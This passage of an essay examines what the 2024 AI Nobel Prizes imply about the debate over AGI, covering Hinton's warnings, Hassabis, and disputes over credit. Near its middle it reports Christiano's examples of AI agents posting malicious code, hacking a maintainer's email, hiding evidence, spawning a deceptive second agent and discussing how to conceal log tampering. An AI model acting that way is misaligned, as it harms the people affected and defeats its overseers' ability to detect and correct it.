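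Whether this works depends on some numbers that nobody knows. Waiting is the better choice if

r × L > D

where D is what people lose by getting AGI later, L is what they would lose in a catastrophe, and r is the amount by which waiting lowers the chance of one. Cancer gives a rough idea of the sizes. It kills almost 10 million people a year, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, a podcast that questions whether superintelligence would deliver the cure at all. Suppose that AGI would end these deaths immediately and that tools would prevent none of them for 20 years, which is very generous to AGI. Then D is about 200 million lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, waiting saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. If AGI would instead prevent all of the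 roughly 60 million deaths that happen each year from any cause, the figure rises to 15 points.

This is crude, since it ignores future generations and everything about life except its length, but it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks AGI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, and that 20 years of research would remove most of the danger, should want to wait even if AGI would greatly improve medicine. On these assumptions, someone who puts the danger at 1 percent shouldn't want to wait, and neither should someone who thinks the danger is large but that the extra years wouldn't reduce it. Some critics of narrow tools also think general-purpose agents would do far more for health than systems like AlphaFold, which would make D larger.

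The delay would also be a big change from what the industry expects. Tegmark told The World in an October 2025 interview, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, that estimates of how long AI would take to catch up with people on the tasks where it still lagged were two, five or ten years.

### Hassabis's wish for more things like AlphaFold

Hassabis has said something very close to what Tegmark and Aguirre want. In an interview published in August 2025, he told The Guardian that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports the headline prediction from the same interview, that AI would change the world ten times as much as industrialization had, and perhaps ten times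 faster.

Hassabis later explained the remark at length, which helps because it is easy to misread on its own. In April 2026 the video journalist Cleo Abram read it back to him in the interview *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, and asked what he had gained and lost when ChatGPT came out and Google put him in charge of all its AI. He said he would have preferred the world's best scientists to work together on the last stages of AGI, in the manner of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and to understand each step before taking the next. He thought this might have taken ten or even twenty years longer. Meanwhile he would have built many specialised systems like AlphaFold, and people could have enjoyed results such as cures for cancer, new energy sources and new materials.

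It didn't happen, he said, because language turned out to be easier than even optimists had expected. DeepMind had thought AI would need perhaps one to three more breakthroughs before it could handle language and abstract concepts. But the transformer, a network design invented by Google researchers, was enough when combined with some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI scaled it up and released it to the public, setting off what Hassabis called a "ferocious" commercial race.

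Hassabis accepts the weak claim, even for benefits as large as a cure for cancer. He also says that a delay of ten or twenty years would have made sense, about as long as Tegmark is willing to wait. These concessions are more persuasive coming from him than from an opponent of AGI, because his company profits from the faster path.

Hassabis doesn't concede the strong claim, however. He describes a slow, careful project to build AGI, with narrow systems providing benefits until it succeeds. Those systems would also use general algorithms that the AGI researchers were developing, so in his account the tools depend on the AGI research. Tegmark would forbid the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI until somebody could guarantee its safety, while Hassabis would have kept building it slowly and learned how to make it safe along the way.

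He also sees some benefits in the faster path. He told Abram that the public can now use AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, that society gets to adjust in steps, and that millions of users find flaws that in-house testing would miss. He called himself a "pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as it is. But in June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up with them.

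### Praise for AI as a plain technical tool

Others have welcomed AI as a tool without taking a position on AGI. In her CNN column *The Nobel committee just entered the AI chat*, published the week of the prizes, Morrow praised the chemistry committee for talking about amino acids and structural biochemistry instead of a perfect future without disease or work. She wrote that the committee treated AI as "a kind of boring, technical tool that runs in the background", and she wished technology executives would do the same.

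Morrow also reports that when a journalist asked whether the committee had considered the AI connection, a member insisted it had judged purely on the science. This counts against Hassabis's suggestion that the Academy had "decided to make a statement", though a committee would probably give that answer in any case. Morrow's complaint was about hype, and the committee's dry tone doesn't show whether narrow systems are enough, because a committee could talk about a very general system in the same way if chemists used one to get a result.

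Two winners of the 2026 medicine prize, Karl Deisseroth and Georg Nagel, made a similar point on 6 December 2026. They shared the prize with Peter Hegemann for optogenetics, a method of controlling nerve signals with light. In an AFP report carried by Geo News, *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), they said that AI could be a new beginning for science if researchers used it as a tool and didn't rely on it entirely. Nagel said that people still have to interpret its answers and "check if this is really true". Deisseroth said that AI helps to show what can be understood, and people can then take the time to understand it, as he does by writing his own text.

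For Deisseroth and Nagel, "tool" describes how a scientist works with AI. In this sense, a biologist can use a chatbot, a very general system, as a tool by checking its reasoning line by line, and can rely too much on AlphaFold, a narrow one, by publishing its predictions unchecked. Deisseroth and Nagel's advice would be just as sensible in a laboratory that had AGI, if people could still control it.

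## Hinton's use of the prize to warn of catastrophe

Hinton was talking about the dangers of AI within hours of hearing about his prize. In a telephone interview included in the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), the interviewer asked what could allay his fears, and Hinton said he wished he had a simple recipe. He said that with climate change, everybody knows people have to stop burning carbon, and the only question is whether they have the political will. With AI, he said, people have much less idea of what will happen or what to do about it. He thought they needed to work out in the next few years whether there was any way to deal with the "existential threat" of AI systems getting out of control and taking over.

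His one proposal was that governments could force the big companies to spend far more on safety research, so that a company like OpenAI couldn't put it "on the back burner". The interviewer brought up the Asilomar conferences, where biologists had agreed among themselves on how to handle the dangers of genetic engineering. Hinton called this a good model but expected AI to be harder to control, because it has many more practical uses than the biologists' techniques.

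When the interviewer asked whether the prize would make a difference, Hinton said he hoped it would make him more credible "when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He was disagreeing with Chomskyan linguists, who deny that large language models understand anything. The Nobel Prize's introduction to the interview goes further, saying he hoped people would take his fears more seriously. The hope he expressed was about understanding, though this is connected to his fears because a system that understands the world could do more in it.

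The University of Toronto held a press conference later that day. After thanking his mentors and students, Hinton said, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." The student was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. In November 2023, he and three other board members dismissed Altman, the company's chief executive, who returned within days. *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* (Hetzner, 2024) notes that Sutskever soon regretted his part in the dismissal. Asked to explain his remark, Hinton said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits".

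According to the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton also said he was "convinced" that AI would bring tremendous benefits in health care, and he hoped for a better life for everybody. He worried that nobody knows whether people can control things more intelligent than themselves. He wanted many of the best young researchers to work on safety, and he wanted governments to force large companies to provide the computing facilities for it.

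When a reporter asked Hinton how he reconciled the award with his warnings, he replied that the Nobel committee had recognised his safety advocacy too, according to BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. The prize citation doesn't support this, because it mentions only the work on neural networks. The chair of the physics committee, Ellen Moons, did say at the award ceremony that safe and ethical use of the technology was "our collective responsibility", but that statement is too general to show that the prize recognised his advocacy.

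### The banquet speech

At a press conference in Stockholm the weekend before the ceremony, Hinton said he didn't regret his work on AI but wished he had thought about safety sooner, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. He also predicted that governments wouldn't regulate weapons that choose their own targets. He pointed out that European rules exempt military uses of AI and that the main arms suppliers are in a race, as reported in CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*. His Nobel lecture the next day was about Boltzmann machines rather than these concerns.

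Hinton returned to his warnings at the Nobel banquet on 10 December 2024, in a speech of about 250 words. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"* prints the whole text. Hinton began with the benefits, saying that both science committees had recognised dramatic progress in AI based on neural networks. This AI, he said, would give people highly intelligent assistants and raise productivity in almost all industries. If everyone shared equally in the gains, it would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity".

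He then turned to harms that people already cause with AI or soon could. He said AI had created divisive echo chambers by showing people content that makes them indignant, and that authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance and criminals for phishing. In the near future, people might use it to make terrible new viruses and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He asked governments and international organisations to deal with all of these harms urgently. None of them requires AI to be smarter than people, and several could come from narrow systems.

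The last part of the speech was about losing control. Hinton argued that people will create "digital beings" more intelligent than themselves (he said "when", not "if") and that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of them. He also argued that companies that want short-term profits won't make safety their top priority. He concluded that research is urgently needed on how to prevent such beings from wanting to take control.

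This conclusion is modest, and it follows even if the danger is fairly small, because research costs little compared with a catastrophe. The claim about companies is easier to dispute. Hinton said "we now have evidence" for it but didn't say what the evidence was. He probably had OpenAI in mind, given what he had said about Altman in October. Hetzner mentions a former team leader's complaint that Altman had given OpenAI's safety team too few resources, but this is evidence about only one company.

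He gave a more general reason at a conference in New York in the spring of 2026. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he compared the race between AI companies to the competition between bands of chimps that made people loyal to their own group and nasty to others. Hinton expects the companies' race to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". The analogy is loose, since companies also compete to please their customers, which should favor AI that at least seems helpful.

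At the Hinton Lectures, a public event on AI safety in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that getting a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it is pursuing the goals they intended. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

Hinton's warning is consistent with the facts behind the other two readings of the prizes. He can agree with Hassabis that a general-AI laboratory made AlphaFold and with Tegmark that AlphaFold is a safe and useful narrow system, because his warning is about systems that didn't exist in 2024.

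### The probabilities he has given

Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, but journalists paraphrase the period differently. Lichtenberg gives it as 30 years, and Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, as "the coming decades". The 50 percent figure Hinton gave in a Nobel Week interview, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), was for AI becoming smarter than people, not for extinction.

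News coverage can confuse Hinton's warnings with other people's. In November 2026, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) appeared in the Danish newspaper B.T. under a headline that means "Nobel-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". Hinton's quoted words in the article are much weaker. He said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within 10 years, and that he was frightened to hear Paul Christiano say it might happen in the next 18 months. The three years also seem to come from Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who gave the main talks at the Hinton Lectures. According to Field, Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A week later, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked Hinton whether AI could exterminate mankind, and he answered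 without giving a number.

| Date | Outcome | Period | Likelihood | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | AI more intelligent than people | "sometime in the next 20 years" | None; "quite a few good researchers" believe it | Hinton |
| 6 December 2024 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, which he then updated to 4 to 19 | "a 50% chance" | Hinton |
| June 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | Within 30 years | 10 to 20 percent | Lichtenberg |
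| October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | The coming decades | 10 to 20 percent | Constantin |
| 13 November 2026 | AI smarter than people | Perhaps within 10 years | None | Hinton, in Danish translation |
| 20 November 2026 | AI exterminates mankind | None | "a significant chance" | Hinton, to Kennedy |

The two percentages fit together if extinction would come from AI that is smarter than people. Then

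P(extinction) = P(smarter AI) × P(extinction, given smarter AI)

If smarter AI has at least a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, its chance of arriving within 30 years is between 50 and 100 percent. An overall extinction risk of 10 to 20 percent then means that smarter AI, once it exists, has a 10 to 40 percent chance of leading to extinction. This estimate combines figures from different years, so it is only a rough guide to what Hinton believes.

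Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the 10 to 20 percent figure was "not grounded on science". He is right that nobody can derive it from data, because nothing like this has happened before, but the same is true of any other figure, including one close to zero. Hinton's numbers are best read as expressing how worried he is. In the Nobel Week interview he said that "we really don't know", and that anybody who is sure it will all be fine, or sure that AI will take over, is crazy.

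### What he has asked for, and whether he prefers narrow AI

Hinton's demands have grown since the award. In 2024 he mostly asked for research, and for governments to make companies pay for it. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he was among more than 100 experts who signed a letter asking for independent oversight of the leading AI companies. By November, Kennedy described him as firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He told her it was good that Anthropic warned people about the dangers, but he wasn't convinced by its argument for continuing in case China gets there first.

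His view of his own work may also have darkened. That autumn, TechRadar's headline *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted him as saying that people might have been better off never developing AI. The statement is tentative, but much gloomier than his remark in Stockholm that he had no regrets.

Hinton didn't recommend narrow AI as the alternative in these speeches and interviews. The assistants he praised at the banquet would work in almost every industry, so they would be fairly general. His own remedy, which he described in August 2025, is for companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for people and protect them. The idea comes from a remark he made during Nobel Week that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He added that evolution had to do a lot of work to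 make that possible, and that the difference in intelligence is small.

He also compared training an AI to raising a child, who learns mainly by copying what they see. Chatbots learn from all the text their makers can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which he thought no parent would use to teach a child to read.

This is quite different from Tegmark's plan to hold back AGI. Hinton said in December 2024 that leading researchers almost all agree that AI will become more intelligent than people, "unless of course we blow ourselves up". Someone who expects that has good reason to ask what goals such AI will have, and less reason to hope for much from narrow tools. Hinton has come closest to Tegmark's view by signing the 2025 statement, which Tegmark's organisation, FLI, published.

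### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

FLI released the statement on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A short introduction says that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

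FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), goes further than the statement by saying that leading figures want controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Hinton signed the statement, but the announcement doesn't quote him, so it's not clear that he agrees with this part.

The announcement counts five Nobel laureates among the first signatories: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 peace prize. (The prize went to the campaign, not to Fihn personally.) Of the five, only Hinton won his prize for work on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the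 month, including those of eight laureates.

Journalists and campaigners cited the prizes. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) introduced Hinton as the "Godfather of AI" and a Nobel winner, and an online petition was titled *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) inaccurately reported a call to suspend AGI rather than superintelligence. That would have been a much more drastic demand, since it would forbid what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build.

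The difference between AGI and superintelligence might not last long in practice. One reader who had signed the statement argued in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that the ban should also cover AGI. Once somebody has a true AGI, the reader wrote, more hardware would let it think faster or run in many copies, and that would already be superintelligence.

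Mowshowitz's essay also describes the dispute that followed. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive. He thought any real policy to carry it out would look much less attractive than the sentence people had signed. He argued that without worldwide coordination, someone would build superintelligence anyway as soon as it became possible, and that an organisation strong enough to stop everyone would have dangerous powers of its own. He also didn't see how anyone could do the research needed to prove safety if building superintelligence was illegal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

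Tegmark replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz argued that the statement was meant to show people how many others oppose a rush to superintelligence, and that detailed policies could come later. He also pointed out that the statement's fiercest critics don't expect superintelligence for years, and if they are right, a sensible ban would stop hardly anything for now.

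Krishnan's description is wrong, because the text doesn't restrict ordinary AI. Dean Ball's questions are harder to answer. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, or how regulators would recognise a system that was about to become superintelligent. A signature from Hinton, or from any number of laureates, doesn't help with either problem.

In a poll FLI published with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this by saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 percent must include people who were undecided and people who would accept a race with some rules.

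### Hopfield's worries and other appeals

Hopfield has warned about AI too. The caption to an AFP photograph in Lichtenberg's article says that both physics laureates warned that their discoveries carried "profound risks to society and humanity". The caption doesn't say which risks worried Hopfield most, or show that he shares Hinton's probability estimates.

Nobel laureates signed or led several more appeals in 2026. In July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and laureates released *We Must Act Now*, which the law firm CMS (2026) summarises as a warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) quotes two economics laureates, Michael Spence and Acemoglu, in support. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that laureates and other experts meeting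 in Rome the same week asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations.

On 13 October, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 researchers in asking for an international body (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). According to Constantin, the body would keep a record of failures and set standards for containing AI models that can hack.

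A laureate's signature matters most when the appeal is about the laureate's own field. Spence and Acemoglu know a great deal about economies, so their signatures are a good reason to read *We Must Act Now*. Wilczek's and Mather's physics prizes give the public very little information about superintelligence.

### What Hinton's expertise covers

In *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?*, published in The New World in autumn 2024, the science writer Philip Ball accepted that Hopfield and Hinton were the right people to reward if the committee wanted to honour this work. But he worried that the prize would "seem to validate" Hinton's "errant comments" on what AI can do and on its existential risks. He wrote that Nobel Prizes are notorious for conferring "undeserved guru status".

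The prize made Hinton more famous. Two months later, strangers were asking him for selfies and a flight attendant had announced his presence to a whole plane, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*. Hemmadi (2024), in *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech*, observed that Hinton was using the win as "another platform" for his warnings. These anecdotes about attention don't show that more people believed him. He had also been well known since leaving Google in 2023, so the prize's effect is hard to separate from the rest of his fame. The Danish headline is a clearer example of what Philip Ball feared, because it put a laureate's authority behind a forecast the laureate hadn't made.

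How much weight Hinton's opinion deserves depends on the claim he is making. He is a leading expert on how neural networks learn, and he is drawing on his career's work when he says that nobody knows exactly how a trained network will behave.

Hinton has less of an advantage in predicting how fast AI will improve. He was right about neural networks when most of the field thought they would never work, which refutes Huang's complaint that "all of his predictions have been wrong". But Hinton was wrong about radiologists. In the Nobel Week interview he said he was "very good at ignoring what other people say", but also that most ideas that contradict everyone else's are mistaken. People therefore can't tell whether to believe his next unpopular idea from his success with one earlier one.

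Whether people could control a more intelligent AI is a separate question, and the answer depends on what goals training produces, what the system can access, and whether anyone would notice it misbehaving. Christiano and others have studied these issues for years, while Hinton admits that he came to them late because he had assumed superintelligence was a long way off. He has no special training in corporate motives or government policy, though he saw one of the companies from inside as a vice-president at Google.

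His defenders can reply that the core of his warning needs little expertise. If nobody knows whether people can control such systems, then research on the question is sensible, and optimists need to explain how they know that people can. Others share his concern. In 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that profit from AI, all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Philip Ball's objection also applies to Hassabis, since a prize for predicting protein shapes doesn't make him an authority on whether AGI would be good for the world.

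Gary Marcus disputes the substance of the warning. After the New York talk, he wrote that researchers "are NOT creating beings" and that language models, which are trained to predict the language of actual beings, produce interactive fiction. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus were right. This seems mistaken, because a system without inner life could still do a lot of damage if it pursued a goal competently.

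At the Hinton Lectures, Christiano gave the example of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had a challenge to complete and posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, hacked the maintainer's email and set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. Sanganee reports another of Christiano's cases, in which OpenAI models got onto the internet, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and discussed how to convince people that they hadn't tampered with the logs.

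These cases are better evidence for Hinton's warning than his Nobel Prize. They show that current systems sometimes deceive people who are in the way of a goal, but not that a system would try to take over the world or would succeed if it tried. Forecasting either within three years requires further assumptions about how quickly AI will improve and how well people will contain it.

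## How much a Nobel Prize can prove about AI

Some commentators think people on every side of the AGI debate have read too much into the prizes. Scientific American's *Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, an opinion essay about the awards, argues that the physics prize honoured "fundamental research about the physical principles of information" and not AI in general. It groups AlphaFold with earlier prize-winning tools, such as blue light-emitting diodes and lithium-ion batteries. On this view, the AlphaFold prize settles no argument about the future of AI, just as the battery prize settled none about the future of chemistry.

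The awards also started disputes about whether the work was physics, who deserved the credit and whether the Academy was following fashion. Each dispute affects how much anyone can infer from the Academy's choice.

### Whether neural networks are physics

Physicists complained on social media within moments of the announcement. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote that it was "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", as Davies (2024) reported in *Is AI physics or chemistry?* Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in Munich, told Scientific American that the research "falls into the field of computer science", and regretted that physicists had lost their one day a year in the spotlight. In Reuters' *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over company's AI research*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called Hinton's work phenomenal but said it didn't develop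 a new theory in physics or solve a longstanding physics problem.

Defenders of the physics prize point to the laureates' methods. In Hopfield's network, the total input to a unit has the same mathematical form as the magnetic field acting on an atom from its neighbours, and physicists use the same energy formula for magnets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote that the connection was obvious from these two equations. Physicists later used the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions, to calculate how many memories such a network can store. Europhysics News' *About the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2025) traces both laureates' networks to spin-glass theory, for which Giorgio Parisi shared the 2021 physics prize.

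Parisi welcomed the 2024 award. He told Scientific American that physics now includes many areas of knowledge that didn't exist in the past, and that the prize should keep spreading into them. Lenka Zdeborová, who studies the statistical physics of computation in Lausanne, defended the award on more practical grounds, saying, "We need the way of thinking we have in physics to study machine learning." The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy agreed that physics is helping researchers understand why deep networks behave as they do, but said its connection with machine learning had weakened when researchers turned to networks in which signals travel only one way.

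The two sides use different tests. Giansiracusa asks what the work did for physics, while the defenders ask where its ideas came from or what physics can do for machine learning. Alfred Nobel's will offers the prize for a "discovery or invention within the field of physics", so the work must belong to the field but doesn't have to include a new theory. A former vice-chair of the Nobel Foundation told Philip Ball, writing in The New World, that the committee tries to interpret Nobel's categories broadly. This has allowed it to honour research in the earth sciences.

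Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, attributed Hinton's physics prize to the lack of a Nobel for mathematics or computer science. She told Reuters that the committee had been "very creative" in pushing him "through the physics route", though she thought the science worthy of a Nobel. *Interdisciplinarity*, a 2018 paper on the prizes, had already called for a better way to credit work that crosses fields. Physics World's *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* joked that physicists would have complained about being overlooked if Hinton and John Hopfield had won the medicine prize instead.

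Whether the physics prize was really for physics has no bearing on AGI, since a network can do the same things whichever university department claims it. But the dispute does bring out a difference between the prizes: the physics prize honours the use of ideas from physics to build learning machines, while the chemistry prize honours a scientific result that people reached with the help of one. The Academy's paper describes how neural networks helped physicists find the Higgs boson, but the physics prize wasn't for that.

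### Who deserves the credit

The best-known complaint is about backpropagation, the method engineers use to train nearly all current neural networks. Marcus wrote in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* that the citation seemed to credit Hinton with inventing the method, and that Hinton had not invented it. Paul Werbos had worked it out in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in Finland in 1970.

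The Academy largely agrees about the history. In its paper, it cites both men and says that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" the scheme in 1986. It credits them instead with what it considers a more important contribution, showing that a network with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are impossible without one. Hinton himself wrote in 2020, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," as quoted by Synced (2020). On the day of the award, he called the prize a recognition of "a large community of people", according to the University of Toronto.

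Werbos had more reason than most to be annoyed, but in *Who is the Real Paul Werbos* (2024) he described Hinton as "a well-meaning innocent bystander". The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, whom Marcus quotes, said Werbos had simply failed to market his work. A commentary in *Fortune* (2024) described the controversy as a sign of a deeper problem with how society rewards innovation.

In an email exchange in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, Grossberg (2024) also complained that he had published the model behind Hopfield's 1984 paper between 1967 and 1972. The physicist Sara Solla replied that he was ignoring Hopfield's more famous 1982 paper. That paper had appeared months before a journal received Grossberg and Michael Cohen's proof that a broad class of such networks settles into a stable state. Grossberg answered that they had first tried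 to submit their article in 1980, to a journal that then stopped publishing. Solla also pointed out that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine, not backpropagation.

The harshest critic was Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years over who deserves credit for ideas in AI. He called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a March 2025 reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), an online notice of a discussion about the prize. His best evidence is a 1972 paper by Shun-Ichi Amari. Like Hopfield's network, Amari's stored patterns by setting its weights to the correlations within them, and it could recall a stored pattern from a similar one.

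Schmidhuber accepts that Hopfield added an analysis of how much the network can store, and an energy function for units that update one at a time. He thinks the change from Amari's simultaneous updates hardly matters in practice. Still, the energy function explains why the network settles, so Hopfield did more than repeat Amari's work.

Amari probably deserved more recognition from the Academy than an entry in a list of references. The charge of plagiarism is harder to support. Schmidhuber points out that Hopfield cited later papers by Amari on a different topic, but this doesn't show that Hopfield had read Amari's 1972 paper. Schmidhuber himself allows that the copying may have been partly unintentional.

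These histories are a reason not to infer from someone's prize that the work wouldn't have happened without them. Several people arrived at backpropagation before Hinton and his colleagues, so the field would very probably have had the method without him, though perhaps later. The same caution applies to DeepMind and AlphaFold.

The link between the two prizes is also less direct than it looks. Schmidhuber calls the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine irrelevant to modern AI. Cristianini (2024), in *AI was central to two of 2024's Nobel prize categories*, says more mildly that Hopfield's work is not much used today, and he traces AlphaFold directly to backpropagation. If he is right, the main connection between the prizes is backpropagation, which the physics citation doesn't name.

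### Whether the Academy was following fashion

Pritchard guessed that the Nobel "got hit by AI hype", and Hall said that the committee didn't want to "miss out on this AI stuff". In an online discussion titled *Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton Awarded Nobel Prizes*, one commenter thought the physics award was so illegitimate that it cast doubt on the chemistry award too. Another replied that different people sit on the two committees.

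The reply is correct but incomplete. The Nobel Foundation's statutes require a separate committee of three to five people for each prize, but these committees only advise the Academy, which awards both prizes and so could have paired them on purpose. Outsiders can't check until at least 2074, because the statutes keep nominations and opinions secret for at least 50 years.

The committee may have chosen Hopfield because neural networks had become fashionable or because the significance of his work had become clear, and the timing fits either explanation. He had waited 42 years when the Academy chose him, two years after ChatGPT made neural networks famous. The statutes allow prizes for older work if its significance "has not become apparent until recently", and the success of chatbots could have made that true of Hopfield's.

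If the Academy was following a fashion when it honoured AI work in 2024, it had stopped by 2026. After the 2024 awards, according to Scientific American's essay, a physicist joked that future physics and chemistry prizes would inevitably go to machine learning. *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026) reports that the latest winners were honoured for a way of controlling nerve cells with light, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, and chemical reactions in which some molecules win out over others. Physicists had used a neural network to produce an image of the Milky Way from the observatory's data, but the physics prize went to Francis Halzen for the observatory and its detection of neutrinos from beyond the solar system.

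### What the prizes showed about Google and its rivals

Three of the five laureates had worked for Google. Reuters reported a debate over the company's dominance of research and wrote that large profits had allowed Google and other big technology companies to outpace universities in publishing groundbreaking AI work. The Associated Press asked whether scientists now need the technology industry, in a story ABC News published as *AI is having its Nobel moment*.

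Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the AP that such discoveries "could not happen without humongous computational power" and huge amounts of data. She said very few companies have that much computing power. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania said that even a fairly modest AI system takes resources "well beyond those of your typical research university". Hassabis said he had modelled DeepMind on Bell Labs, the American industrial laboratory where several Nobel laureates worked. He thought this kind of research needed a lot of patience and support, and credited Google with both.

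Hinton said that the advances in neural networks had come from "basic, curiosity-driven research" and not from "throwing money at applied problems". Giansiracusa wanted more public investment in research, because he thought much of the industry was busy making money from chatbots and advertisements. Axios reported that some researchers worried that the cost of AI research could concentrate power over the technology in companies that focus on profit.

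The prizes are weaker evidence of Google's dominance than the count of three laureates suggests, because only Hassabis and Jumper did their prizewinning work there. Hopfield and Hinton did theirs before Google existed, and Baker did his at a university. But corporate research did play a part in the physics prize, since Hopfield's 1982 paper lists both Bell Labs and the California Institute of Technology as his affiliations. Wing's explanation fits chatbots better than AlphaFold, which, as Aguirre noted, needed very little computation by comparison.

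Patience and support may explain more of DeepMind's success than its goal of building AGI does. If so, the credit belongs to how the laboratory was run, which other institutions could copy without pursuing AGI. Bell Labs researchers, for example, won Nobel Prizes without that goal.

### Messages that commentators found in the prizes

Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in *Nobel Prizes and AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the two AI prizes and the 2024 economics prize together "send a remarkable message". Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues won the economics prize for studies of how institutions form and affect prosperity. They found that inclusive institutions bring lasting benefits to everyone, while extractive ones bring short-term gains to the people in power. Rotenberg took Hassabis's prize to represent the promise of AI, Hinton's to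 represent its dangers, and Acemoglu's to represent a way forward, through institutions that spread the gains from technology widely.

This is a sensible outline for AI policy. Acemoglu has written about how societies share the benefits of new technology, from windmills to Silicon Valley. But the citation for his prize doesn't mention AI, and Hinton's prize was for work he did decades before he began to warn about it. The economics prize also has its own committee. The message is therefore Rotenberg's, and he could have made the same case if none of the three men had won.

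Marcus said the chemistry award was, as far as he could tell, "the first Nobel Prize for Neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older programs. He saw Hassabis and Hinton as representing two paths for the field, and preferred Hassabis's. AlphaFold's design may well support this view, but the award adds little evidence, because the chemistry committee was judging a result about proteins and didn't have to choose between theories of AI.

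### What a Nobel Prize selects for

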